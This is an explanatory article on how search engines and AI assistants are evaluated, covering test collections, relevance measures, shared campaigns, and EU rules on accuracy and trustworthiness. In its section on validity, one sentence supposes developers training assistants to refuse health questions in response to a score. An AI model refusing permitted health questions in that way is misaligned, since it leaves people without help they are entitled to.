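# Relevance, truthfulness and trustworthiness as goals for evaluating search engines and AI assistants

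## What search engines, assistants and shared evaluation campaigns are

An information access system is a system through which people find or receive information, such as a search engine, a recommender or an AI assistant that answers questions. Researchers have run experiments on these systems since the late 1950s. Since 1992, much of that work has been done in shared evaluation campaigns, in which many teams run their systems on the same task and data and the organisers score them all in the same way. For most of this history, the scores have measured relevance, the degree to which a document or answer addresses the user's information need. A page can be relevant to a medical question and still answer it incorrectly. The method of using tasks, judges and scores was designed with library card indexes in mind, and researchers now want to use it to measure truthfulness and trustworthiness too.

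### From a ranked list to a written answer

Someone with a runny nose might want to know whether antibiotics help against a cold. They do not, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. A search engine compares the query with an index of pages it built in advance, scores each page and sorts the pages by score. *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference* (Soboroff and Awad, 2026) describes the result as an ordered list with the documents most likely to satisfy the need at the top. The user opens two or three of them, perhaps notices that a health service and a supplement shop disagree, and decides which to believe.

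An AI assistant returns a few paragraphs instead. It is built on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to produce plausible new text. An LLM can write about antibiotics without looking anything up, but many assistants do look things up, usually through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In the simplest form of RAG, the system turns the user's question into one or more search queries, a retrieval component returns a ranked list of documents, and the system passes the best ones to the language model along with the question. The model then writes an answer from them, usually with citations. *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Alaofi, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) notes that some systems generate first and retrieve afterwards, and that others alternate between the two several times before the user sees anything. All of these systems still contain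 a search engine, but its ranked list goes to the language model, and the user may never see it.

An assistant chooses which of the retrieved documents to use and which to link, and combines them into one text. If two of ten pages contradict the other eight, a person scanning a list of results may notice, but a person reading one fluent paragraph with a couple of links is much less likely to. Citations help only readers who follow them.

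A second difference is that a RAG system can produce a false answer from correct material. A traditional search engine does not alter the pages it finds, so its accuracy depends on theirs. Alaofi and colleagues cite the case of Jake Moffatt, an Air Canada customer. A chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told Moffatt that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, although the same reply linked to the page with the correct rule. Air Canada refused the claim, but a tribunal in British Columbia ruled in Moffatt's favour, finding that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate.

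The two forms do shade into each other. Search engines have for years placed direct answers and information boxes around their lists.

### Cranfield and the test collection

To compare two systems fairly, a researcher needs to give both the same documents and the same questions, and needs a record of which documents answer which question. Together, these three things make up a test collection. The questions are called topics, and a topic usually states what the person wants more fully than the few words typed into a search box. The record consists of relevance judgements, or "qrels". A system's complete output on the task is called a run.

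The idea came out of a dispute among librarians in the 1950s, when advocates of rival indexing schemes argued about them largely without data. Cyril Cleverdon, librarian of the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield in England, proposed to test the schemes. For the first experiment, the project indexed 18,000 aeronautics papers under each of four schemes and searched them with 1,200 questions. Each question came from one paper, and a search succeeded if it found that paper. In *The Significance of the Cranfield Tests on Index Languages*, Cleverdon (1991) recalled that all four schemes succeeded roughly 74 to 82 per cent of the time.

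That design deliberately avoided relevance judgements. In an earlier contest, two groups had each searched some 15,000 documents and then met to compare results, and at the end of the second day they were still arguing about what the first question meant. *On the history of evaluation in IR* (Robertson, 2008) describes the criticisms of the new design. Questions written from a known document may be unrealistic, finding that one document is a poor test of a search, and the measure took no account of the useless papers retrieved with it.

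The second experiment, which ended in 1966, set the pattern researchers still follow. Cleverdon's team wrote to about 200 authors of recent papers and asked them to state the problem each paper addressed as a question, add any further questions that had come up, and grade the references they had cited on a scale of 1 to 5. Those references became a collection of 1,400 documents. Six students then spent three months screening the documents against 279 questions, and the person who had asked each question made the final decision on whatever looked relevant. *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020) reports that the copy researchers use today has 1,398 abstracts and 225 queries, with a judgement for every pair.

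Searching on the plain words of the documents did better than almost all the elaborate indexing languages, which startled people at the time. The evaluation method outlasted the finding, but it rests on large simplifications. Soboroff (2024) lists several of them in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*. The method assumes that the information need stays fixed and that the relevance of one document does not depend on the others the user has already read. It uses one set of judgements for all users, although judges disagree. It also treats relevance as similarity of topic, so a page that recommends antibiotics for a cold can count as a success. More generally, Soboroff writes that such scores measure a system against an answer key, "not with respect to the universe".

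### Pooling

Judging every document against every question worked for 1,400 abstracts, but the first TREC collections held 500,000 to a million documents. With 50 topics, a typical number, even 500,000 documents would have required 25 million judgments. In 1975, Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen had proposed a way to avoid judging every document, as part of a plan for an "ideal" test collection that British funders declined to pay for.

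In pooling, each team submits its runs, and the organisers take the top documents for each topic (the top 100, say) from each selected run and merge them into one pool without duplicates. Assessors judge every document in the pool and no others. The organisers then compute the scores, treating unjudged documents as not relevant.

The last step assumes that enough different systems will together find nearly all the relevant documents, if their results are examined deeply enough. Justin Zobel tested this in 1998 by rescoring each run without the relevant documents that only it had found, as if its team had never taken part. If pooling were badly unfair to newcomers, scores would have changed a lot. In the TREC-5 collection, these documents raised a run's score by 0.5 per cent on average and 3.5 per cent at most, and in TREC-3 the average was 2.2 per cent.

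According to Robertson, this reassurance depends on reasonably deep pools, a collection that is not too big, and a good range of systems, preferably including some with people steering the search. A 2005 TREC collection had pools that were too shallow for its size. One type of document filled them, which biased the judgements against systems that retrieved other types. A system that works in a new way is most at risk, because the best documents it retrieves may be ones that nobody judged.

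### Precision, recall and nDCG

Once the judgements exist, scoring is arithmetic. The two oldest measures are:

precision = relevant documents retrieved ÷ all documents retrieved

recall = relevant documents retrieved ÷ all relevant documents in the collection

Raising recall tends to lower precision, and vice versa. When Cleverdon's team counted a document as found if it shared at least one term with the question, recall was 95 per cent and precision 0.9 per cent. Requiring four shared terms raised precision to 7.6 per cent and cut recall to about 38 per cent. For a ranked list, researchers usually compute precision and recall at a cut-off, such as the top ten, and average each over the topics, weighting every topic equally.

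Neither measure registers the order of documents above the cut-off, or the difference between a page that covers the question fully and one that touches on it. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) handles both. The assessor gives each document a grade *g*, say 0 for not relevant, 1 for partly and 2 for highly relevant. The measure divides each grade by a number that grows with rank, so that a good document counts for less the further down it sits, and adds up the results to the cut-off *k*:

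DCG@k = g₁/log₂(2) + g₂/log₂(3) + … + gₖ/log₂(k + 1)

nDCG@k = DCG@k ÷ IDCG@k

IDCG is the same sum for the ideal ranking, with the best documents first, so a perfect list scores 1. Some versions use 2ᵍ − 1 in place of *g*, which favours the top grades more strongly. Here is an invented ranking of five pages for the question about antibiotics and colds. The assessor grades only how fully each page addresses the question.

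| Rank | Page | Grade | Divisor | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blog post whose author credits antibiotics with curing a cold | 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | Shop page for cough sweets | 0 | 1.58 | 0.00 |
| 3 | Health service page on why antibiotics do not work on colds | 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | History of penicillin with one paragraph on colds | 1 | 2.32 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Opening hours of a pharmacy | 0 | 2.58 | 0.00 |

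DCG is 3.43. If the collection holds no other relevant pages, the ideal order of grades is 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, which gives 2 + 1.26 + 0.5 = 3.76. So nDCG@5 is 3.43 ÷ 3.76, or about 0.91. If grades 1 and 2 both count as relevant, precision at five is 0.6 and recall is 1.

If the blog post and the health service page swap places, the user's first result goes from false to true, but nDCG stays at 0.91 because both pages have grade 2. Precision and recall don't change either. The formula is working correctly, but it scores pages only by the grades the judges gave them, so the judging instruction has to change before the score can reflect truth.

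The discount is less suitable in a RAG system because it models a person who loses patience while reading down a list. A language model can take in far more results than a person can, so Alaofi and colleagues suggest that recall may be a better measure for RAG.

### TREC, NTCIR and CLEF

Good judgements cost money. A typical TREC track takes about six contractors two to four weeks, and Soboroff gives this cost as a reason to run campaigns instead of having everyone build their own collections.

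The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, every year since 1992. Each year has several tracks, each a themed exercise with its own task and data. In 2025, 73 groups from 23 countries took part in ten tracks, of which RAG was the most popular. The 2026 round had seven tracks. The timetable in NIST's *Call for Participation* (2026) had most teams submitting their runs between June and August, judgements and scores due back around the end of September, and the conference in November. Many of the judges are NIST's own assessors, mostly retired intelligence analysts, whom NIST staff train for each track.

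NIST publishes and archives all the results under the name of the organisation that submitted them. Participants may write about the results elsewhere, but the conditions of participation forbid advertising claims based on TREC results. This seems a sensible rule, because a score depends so much on one task and one answer key.

NTCIR is the Japanese counterpart, run by the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo. The project began in late 1997, and its first workshop was held in August and September 1999 with 28 groups from six countries. A round takes about 18 months, according to Kando's *From Shared Tasks to Communities* (2026). The nineteenth round has 14 exercises, which NTCIR calls tasks, and ends with a conference on 8–10 December 2026. Teams send the task's organisers their runs, a description of their system and a paper, and NTCIR's *What participants must do* rules out anonymous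 participation. Who judges the runs depends on the task, and Kando's checklist for organisers includes the choice between people and LLMs.

CLEF began in 2000 as a European offshoot of TREC's track on searching across languages and, like TREC, meets every year. Its initials originally stood for Cross-Language Evaluation Forum, but since 2010 they have stood for Conference and Labs of the Evaluation Forum. A non-profit association has backed the series since 2013. Outside researchers propose its exercises, called labs, and peer reviewers select them. *Report on the 16th Conference and Labs of the Evaluation Forum* (Carrillo-de-Albornoz, Faggioli and colleagues, 2025) records that 14 of 20 proposals were selected for 2025. Participants must submit working notes describing their systems, and each lab arranges its own judging. Biomedical experts write the reference answers for BioASQ, a lab on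 medical question answering. The organisers of ELOQUENT, a lab on the quality of generated text, designed its tasks to need as little human assessment as possible.

The main lasting product of a campaign is its test collection. Years later, a researcher who never took part can run a new system on the old topics and compare its score with the published ones. NTCIR also makes the submitted runs available for research. Test collections can be reused for ranked lists because the judgement of a document still applies when a different system retrieves it. This doesn't work for generated answers, since a new system writes new sentences that nobody has judged. Soboroff and Awad call this a barrier to research, and in 2026 TREC added a track, AutoJudge, to test automatic grading methods.

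Alaofi and colleagues wondered in 2024 whether cheap automatic judgements might end the campaigns, after years of falling participation. But participation in TREC has since risen, from 46 groups in 2023 to 68 in 2024 and 73 in 2025.

### Relevance, truthfulness, support, credibility and trust

People use these words loosely, and treating them as interchangeable causes a lot of confusion about what an evaluation has measured. The question about antibiotics and colds is enough to show how they differ.

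The blog post in the table is relevant because it addresses the question, but it is not truthful. Truthfulness here means that what a system states or shows agrees with the best available evidence, regardless of intent. An assistant that recommends antibiotics for a cold has therefore given an untruthful answer, whether or not a program can lie. An answer can also be true but less relevant. "Antibiotics treat bacterial infections" is true, but someone with a cold would still have to work out whether antibiotics would help.

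A sentence is supported when the source it cites backs it, whether or not the sentence is true. If an assistant writes that antibiotics cure colds and cites a blog post that says so, the sentence is supported but false. If it writes that antibiotics do not cure colds and cites a pharmacy's opening hours, the sentence is true but unsupported. TREC's assessors check whether the cited document is relevant and whether it backs the sentence. They do not currently check whether the sentence is true, and Soboroff and Awad acknowledge that checking support catches only some of the false statements that language models generate. A high support score is therefore good evidence that a system reports its sources faithfully, but much weaker evidence that a patient should act on the answer.

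Credibility is how believable a source appears from signs such as its author, its publisher and the evidence it offers. The health service page has high credibility, and the blog post would gain some if its author added a photo of themselves in a white coat and a list of references. These signs are useful because they often go with accuracy, but they are easy to imitate.

The most important terms to distinguish are trust and trustworthiness. Trust is a reader's reliance on an assistant, such as believing its advice about colds when deciding whether to ask a doctor for antibiotics. Trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that reliance. A survey in which nine out of ten users are happy to follow an assistant's medical advice measures trust, and the assistant may still be wrong about colds. One correct answer doesn't show that a system is trustworthy either, since it has to be right across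 many questions and give some warning when it may be wrong. Trustworthiness can also cover much more than accuracy, as it does in the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which a European Commission expert group published in 2019.

### Kinds of evidence

Robertson describes a tension between laboratory and real-world studies that has existed since the field began. Researchers in a laboratory can control the conditions and expect reliable comparisons, but the set-up is artificial. When they study real behaviour outside the laboratory, the results are noisy and hard to interpret. Kando compares laboratory testing of a system to the test-tube stage of drug development, which is followed by phases with human subjects. No single kind of study covers every step from a definition to a patient's decision.

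Conceptual analysis comes before any measurement. It can settle what "trustworthy" should mean for a search engine and whether a proposed score measures that or only something related, but it cannot show how well any system performs.

Test-collection experiments compare how well systems do on a particular task, as scored against a particular answer key. They are easy to repeat once the collection exists, and they are the campaigns' main product. The system that scores best does not necessarily serve people better. Andrew Turpin and Falk Scholer showed in 2006 that test collections may reflect real use poorly, and Alaofi and colleagues complain that the problem has had little attention.

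Because those experiments rest on judgements, researchers also study the judges. They give the same pages to several people, or to a person and an LLM, then measure how much the grades differ and whether the differences would change which system scores best. Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong about the subject of a page, such as colds.

Researchers run experiments with people to measure how an answer affects its readers. They might show a correct answer about antibiotics to a randomly chosen half of the participants and an incorrect one to the rest, and then compare what the two groups believe. Because the assignment is random, they can attribute a difference in beliefs to the answer. However, the participants are usually not ill, and they know they are in a study.

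Auditors put a set of questions to the systems that the public uses and check the responses. An audit can establish how often a named search engine or assistant gave wrong answers to those questions in a given month. The auditors rarely know why the answers were wrong, and the company may have changed the system by the time they publish.

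## What the EU guidelines ask for, and which parts EU law has taken up

In June 2018 the European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI, with 52 members from universities, companies and civil society. The group published draft ethics guidelines that December, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text on 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The guidelines cover AI in general and predate ChatGPT by more than three years. The group asked developers to make systems accurate, to be open about what those systems cannot do, and not to deceive users. It did not make relevance or truthfulness a goal. EU law has since turned some of the group's requests into duties, but its accuracy rule covers only systems classed as high-risk, which ordinary search engines and assistants are not.

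### Three components, four principles, seven requirements

The group defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, where robust means that a system is reliable both technically and in its social setting. It left the lawful component to existing legislation and wrote about the other two.

The ethical part starts from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Explicability means that people can find out what a system is for, what it can do and, as far as possible, how its decisions are explained. These principles are too abstract to apply directly, so the High-Level Expert Group on AI derived seven requirements from them. *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, also by the group, gives the topics under each requirement.

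| Requirement | Topics |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights, human agency, human oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Resilience to attack, fall-back plans, accuracy, reliability, reproducibility |
| Privacy and data governance | Respect for privacy, quality and integrity of data, access to data |
| Transparency | Traceability, explainability, communication |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoidance of unfair bias, accessibility |
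| Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainability, social impact, society and democracy |
| Accountability | Auditability, reporting of negative impact, trade-offs, redress |

### The passages that bear on information

The group defines accuracy as a system's ability to make correct judgements, such as putting information into the right category, or correct predictions, recommendations or decisions. Where occasional errors are unavoidable, the group wants the system to indicate how likely they are. It considers accuracy most important where a system directly affects people's lives. A footnote contrasts inaccurate shopping recommendations, which the group thinks raise little ethical concern, with inaccurate assessments of whether a prisoner should get parole. An assistant's inaccurate answer about antibiotics falls somewhere between the two.

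The guidelines' definition of accuracy suits a program that sorts X-rays, because doctors can establish the diagnosis and count the errors. It is harder to apply to a search engine, where a "correct recommendation" could mean a relevant page or a true one. The blog post that credits antibiotics with curing a cold is relevant but false. Anyone measuring accuracy has to choose between the two meanings, and the guidelines do not specify which to use.

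The group calls a system reliable if it works properly across a range of inputs and situations, and reproducible if it behaves the same way when someone repeats a test under the same conditions. An assistant that gives correct advice about "a cold" but incorrect advice about "a runny nose" has a reliability problem, even if it repeats both answers word for word.

Under transparency, the experts ask for traceability, which means that developers should document the data, labelling and algorithms behind a system's decisions so that someone can later find out why a decision was wrong. This documentation describes how the system works, and it helps a reader less than a citation that supports a particular sentence. Transparency also covers communication. The experts ask developers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system and what it can and cannot do, which may include its accuracy.

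The passage on human agency comes closest to describing what a search engine is for. Users should be able to make their own informed decisions, and AI systems should help them make better choices in line with their goals. Helping users toward their goals resembles relevance, which also depends on what the user is trying to do. But the experts were concerned with autonomy and did not write about whether a list of results meets a need.

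The guidelines address deception in two places. Under autonomy, AI systems should not deceive or manipulate people without justification. This wording suggests a design that works against the user, so it would be hard to apply to Air Canada's chatbot, which got the bereavement fare wrong. Under fairness, the use of AI should never lead to people being deceived. This concerns the effect on people, so it arguably covers unintentional errors too.

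Finally, the group asks developers to consider effects on institutions and democracy as well as on individuals, and to take particular care around elections. For example, if an assistant gave a few hundred thousand people the wrong polling date, no single user's complaint would reveal the harm to the election.

Neither relevance nor truthfulness appears among the principles, the requirements or the topics in the table. In the European Commission's summary of the seven requirements, the word "relevant" describes only stakeholders, and "truth" does not occur. This is not very surprising, because the group was writing for makers of all kinds of AI, and most of those systems in 2019 sorted, scored or predicted things. Researchers who cite the guidelines as grounds for measuring truthfulness are therefore interpreting them, mostly based on what they say about accuracy.

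### The assessment list

The 2019 document ended with a draft list of questions to help developers apply the requirements. The group invited organisations to try the list from 26 June to 1 December 2019. Over 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, and the feedback included fifty in-depth interviews with companies, according to DataEthics' *New Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*. The group then shortened the list, removed overlaps and some ambiguous adjectives, and separated legal obligations from recommendations. It published the revised list, known as ALTAI, on 17 July 2020.

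Five of ALTAI's questions concern accuracy. In paraphrase:

1. Could low accuracy have critical, adversarial or damaging consequences?
2. Have you taken steps to ensure that the data are up to date, complete, of high quality and representative of the setting in which the system will run?
3. Do you monitor and document the system's accuracy?
4. Have you considered whether the system's own operation could invalidate the data or assumptions behind its training?
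5. Do you make sure that users know what level of accuracy to expect?

The fourth question is especially relevant to search because, if assistants write web pages that other assistants later retrieve, the systems are changing the material they depend on.

A footnote warns that accuracy may not be the most suitable measure, and suggests also looking at false positives, false negatives and the F1 score. F1 combines the precision and recall described earlier into one number:

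F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The invented ranking of five pages about colds had a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 1.2 ÷ 1.6, or 0.75. Like precision and recall, F1 does not measure whether the pages are true.

ALTAI has no pass mark. *E-LENS*, a 2025 paper on AI ethics assurance, describes the questions as mostly simple yes/no checks (*E-LENS* (2025)).

 

The list also came with no criterion for judging the answers. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports this criticism, along with the complaint that businesses assess themselves. The list is voluntary and had no certification scheme when it came out, as the law blog Inside Privacy noted. Unlike a team in a shared evaluation campaign, the developer decides which questions apply, answers them and judges whether the answers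 are good enough.

In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), Borg, Bronson and colleagues applied the list to a prototype that brakes a car when it detects a pedestrian. Two of the researchers drafted answers, two more revised them for ethics, and four from industry checked the result. They found most of the list usable. The questions on robustness and accuracy all applied, but they were so broad that the developer had to make its own case that it had done enough. The team wanted the list to refer explicitly to existing safety standards.

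Everyone agrees on what a pedestrian is, so Borg and colleagues could define a false positive (braking for nothing) and a false negative (missing a pedestrian) and decide which was worse. For a search engine or an assistant, someone first has to decide what counts as an error. But some questions the team set aside, such as whether people form unhealthy attachments to a system, are relevant to chatbots.

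### What the AI Act made binding

When the Commission set up the expert group, it had no plans for a new law. According to the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, the Commission changed its mind after the group pointed out legal gaps, civil society organisations demanded binding rules and some companies asked for legal certainty. The Commission published a White Paper in February 2020, and the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

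The Act refers to the guidelines in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it but create no duties. Under Recital 7, the common rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account. Recital 27 lists the seven requirements but calls them "non-binding ethical principles". Under Recital 165, providers of systems that are not high-risk should be encouraged to draw up codes of conduct and voluntarily apply some or all of the high-risk rules.

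The binding counterparts are in the AI Act's articles on high-risk systems. Intertek's *When is AI a safety function* (2026) lists them as record-keeping (Article 12), transparency (Article 13), human oversight (Article 14), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). The transparency requirement is mainly meant to help the organisation that deploys a system understand its output and use it properly.

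Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout their lifecycle, and to declare that level and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. The article doesn't set a numerical threshold or prescribe a metric. Its second paragraph (as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission to work with metrology and benchmarking bodies to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Test collections are one model for this work.

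A declared figure also describes only the version that the provider tested. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hospital triage system that its provider retrains every night for about a month during an outbreak. Its accuracy stays stable, yet many clinicians think it has become a different system that needs a new assessment. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", and Ferrario wants providers to report on trustworthiness in a standard form so that others can compare versions. Deciding when a system has become a different one would be especially difficult for search, where the index and the model both change often.

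But Article 15 does not cover most search engines or assistants, because it applies only to high-risk systems. These are either safety-related parts of regulated products such as cars and medical devices (Annex I) or stand-alone systems for listed uses such as hiring, education and border control (Annex III). An assistant that ranks job applicants is therefore covered, but the same model is not covered when it answers a question about colds for the general public.

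The duties do not yet apply, even to high-risk systems. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most stand-alone systems, but the authorities and technical standards needed to apply them were behind schedule, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026). The Commission had proposed a postponement in November 2025. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

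| AI Act duty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on certain manipulative and deceptive techniques (Article 5) | Applies since February 2025 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | Apply since August 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking of generated content (Article 50) | Applies since 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
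| Accuracy and other high-risk duties, stand-alone systems | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| Accuracy and other high-risk duties, regulated products | Start on 2 August 2028 |

The transparency duties in Article 50 do apply to assistants, because they hold regardless of a system's risk class, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). They write part of the experts' guidance on communication into law. Providers must let people know that they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious, and must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it. Older systems have a later deadline for marking, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives. An assistant that recommends antibiotics for a cold can comply with these duties, because they require disclosure that the advice came from a machine but don't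 require the advice to be correct.

Article 5 is the legal provision closest to the guidelines' passages on deception, but it is much narrower. It concerns techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive, or that work below people's awareness, and that distort behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. An ordinary factual error does not meet that description.

Recital 110 of the Act lists the spread of false content among the systemic risks of general-purpose models, the kind that power assistants. Developers of the most capable of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks. This is probably the closest the Act comes to addressing truthfulness in everyday assistants, but it concerns large-scale harm from a model and sets no standard for individual answers.

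### ChatGPT as a search engine

A different law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), now regulates more of how an assistant handles information. Its heaviest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to that group as a Very Large Online Search Engine, as it announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to be designated.

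OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold, so the legal question was whether a service that writes an answer counts as a search engine. Article 3(j) of the DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. In February, Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued for reading the definition by function, which would include services that synthesise answers. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* gave a simpler reason for including ChatGPT, which is that it can send a user to a website on request.

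*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists the duties that come with designation. OpenAI must assess the systemic risks of its service, take measures to reduce them, submit to independent audits and publish transparency reports. It must also give approved outside researchers access to data for studying those risks, and other researchers may use any data publicly accessible on its interface. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation, is already using the access rules to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, take readers away from news sites.

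The risks OpenAI must examine include illegal content and harm to health, minors, fundamental rights, elections and public security. Falsehood is not a separate category, but wrong advice about antibiotics would count as a risk to health, and a wrong polling date as a risk to elections. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the assessment should also cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources, which would have regulators examine something close to what the evaluation campaigns measure. The European Commission has given OpenAI until January 2027 to comply, so no assessment is due yet.

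How much of ChatGPT these duties cover is disputed. It searches the web for some questions and answers others from the model alone, and the Commission calls it a "hybrid service". *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) sets out the narrow view that the designation covers retrieval but not most conversation. On that view, a request for the names of the candidates in a local election would fall under the DSA, while a discussion of whom to vote for might not.

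Vermeulen and Lemoine think a broader view is possible. The decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and OpenAI must assess risks from "related systems" as well as from the search service. They think the chat function is arguably one of these systems. Even if it is not, they argue, OpenAI must assess how the underlying model affects the information people receive.

The broader view makes more practical sense. Someone who asks ChatGPT about antibiotics may not notice whether it searched the web before replying, and an answer written without a search gives them no retrieved pages to check. Under the narrow view, the law would not cover that answer. However, the Commission has not yet said how far it expects OpenAI's assessment to go, and a court might prefer the narrow view because the definition of a search engine depends on searching websites.

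## Turning the EU requirements into goals that can be measured

Neither the EU guidelines nor the laws that followed them contain a method for measuring whether an assistant's answers are accurate. To score accuracy, researchers first have to decide what it means for a system that informs people and how a judge would recognise it in an answer. The evaluation campaigns have found workable ways to define and judge accuracy, citations and fairness. Explainability and accountability have proved much harder, and a team that tried to test language models against the AI Act had to leave both unscored.

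### From a requirement to a score

Turning a requirement into a score takes six steps. The following invented example applies all six to accuracy, using the question about antibiotics and colds.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Technical robustness and safety, which includes accuracy |
| Goal | What a system tells people about health agrees with the best available evidence |
| Observable property | The answer tells the reader that antibiotics do not help against a cold |
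| Task | Each system answers 50 health questions in everyday wording, including "Will antibiotics help my cold?" |
| Judging instruction | "Does the answer tell the reader that antibiotics help, that they do not help, or neither?" |
| Measure | The share of the 50 answers that match a key written by doctors |

Each row involves a choice. The expert group's definition of accuracy would also have allowed a goal about relevance, which an answer copied from the blog post would have met. "Antibiotics treat bacterial infections" is true but counts as "neither" under this instruction. The wording of the task also matters, because an assistant that handles the neutral question well might still accept the false premise of "Which antibiotic should I take for my cold?"

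The measure also does not distinguish false answers from admissions of not knowing. Suppose two assistants each get 40 of the 50 questions right. The first gives false advice on the remaining ten, while the second gives false advice on two and admits on eight that it does not know. Both score 80 per cent, so it would be sensible to report the share of false answers separately.

It is easiest to change the goal by accident when writing the judging instruction. *Evaluating the Modesty of RAG Systems at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task* (Sakai, Tao and colleagues) describes a task in which systems answer questions about films and list the nuggets behind each answer (single-sentence claims taken from retrieved passages). An LLM judge decides whether the answer is correct "assuming that the nuggets are factually correct". This is reasonable for films, because the passages come from Wikipedia and a Star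 Wars encyclopedia, and the organisers checked that each question could be answered correctly from at least one of them. But if someone used the same instruction for health questions and ordinary web pages, a blog post could supply the nugget "antibiotics cure colds", and the answer "yes, take antibiotics" would pass. The score would still be called accuracy, but it would measure whether the nuggets support the answer, even when they are false.

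*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar sequence from the social sciences, where researchers have spent more than fifty years measuring disputed ideas such as democracy and ideology. It distinguishes the "background concept", meaning everything people might understand by a word, from the "systematized concept", an explicit definition tied to things one can observe. Only after this definition is settled do researchers build the instrument, such as guidelines for judges and a scoring rule, and take measurements with it. In the table, the requirement is the background concept, the goal and the observable property form the systematized concept, and the last three rows are the instrument. Separating these stages lets doctors and patients argue about the definition without having to understand the scoring software.

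No one has a true accuracy score to compare the new one with, so Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence that an instrument is valid. One is content validity, which here would mean that the 50 questions cover the health problems people ask about. Another is discriminant validity, which the score would lack if it mostly measured how fluent the answers were. Researchers should also consider consequential validity, which concerns what happens once people use the score. For example, developers might respond by training assistants to refuse health questions. Even if an instrument is valid for film questions, researchers need to check it again before using it for medicine.

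Researchers often skip this checking. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang et al., 2025) reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and found that 34 reported no explicit verification or validation.

### Published lists of goals

Several researchers have published lists of what a good search engine or assistant should do. The lists from language-model research include truthfulness, while those that grew out of the ethics debate in information retrieval are organised around fairness and transparency.

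ELOQUENT, the CLEF lab on the quality of generated text, calls trustworthiness "a many-faceted notion" that includes topical relevance, truthfulness, discourse competence (handling a conversation or a longer text), reasoning in language, controllability, and robustness across varied input. This definition is unusual because it names both relevance and truthfulness. It also includes qualities that have little to do with whether people should rely on a system, since an assistant can converse fluently while giving bad advice. The lab treats cultural fit, self-assessment and the limits of models' knowledge as separate subjects.

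Jussi Karlgren, one of the lab's organisers, proposed a longer list in *How good are generative language models at their job* (2024). It has ten top-level criteria: language, consistency, topical competence, veracity, social awareness, effectiveness, compliance, common sense, discourse and creativity. Effectiveness means staying within budgets for time, computing and hardware, common sense means being able to reason in language, and creativity means being interesting and fun to use. Veracity is the truthfulness of the output, while topical competence is whether the system knows a subject well enough for people to trust what it says about it. The difference between giving one true answer and having a record of true answers is close to the difference between truthfulness and trustworthiness. Relevance is not one of the ten criteria, although the slides mention it as one of the philosopher Paul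 Grice's maxims of conversation.

Tetsuya Sakai's SWAN, published in 2023, is a framework for auditing text-based conversational systems. Its criteria include groundedness, which Sakai and colleagues define as whether an answer is backed by proper evidence, and modesty, which means that a system's stated confidence is high when it is right and low when it is wrong. Modesty is a form of calibration, but Sakai's version scores overconfidence and underconfidence separately. This matters for health advice, where overconfidence in a false answer will usually do more harm than underconfidence in a true one.

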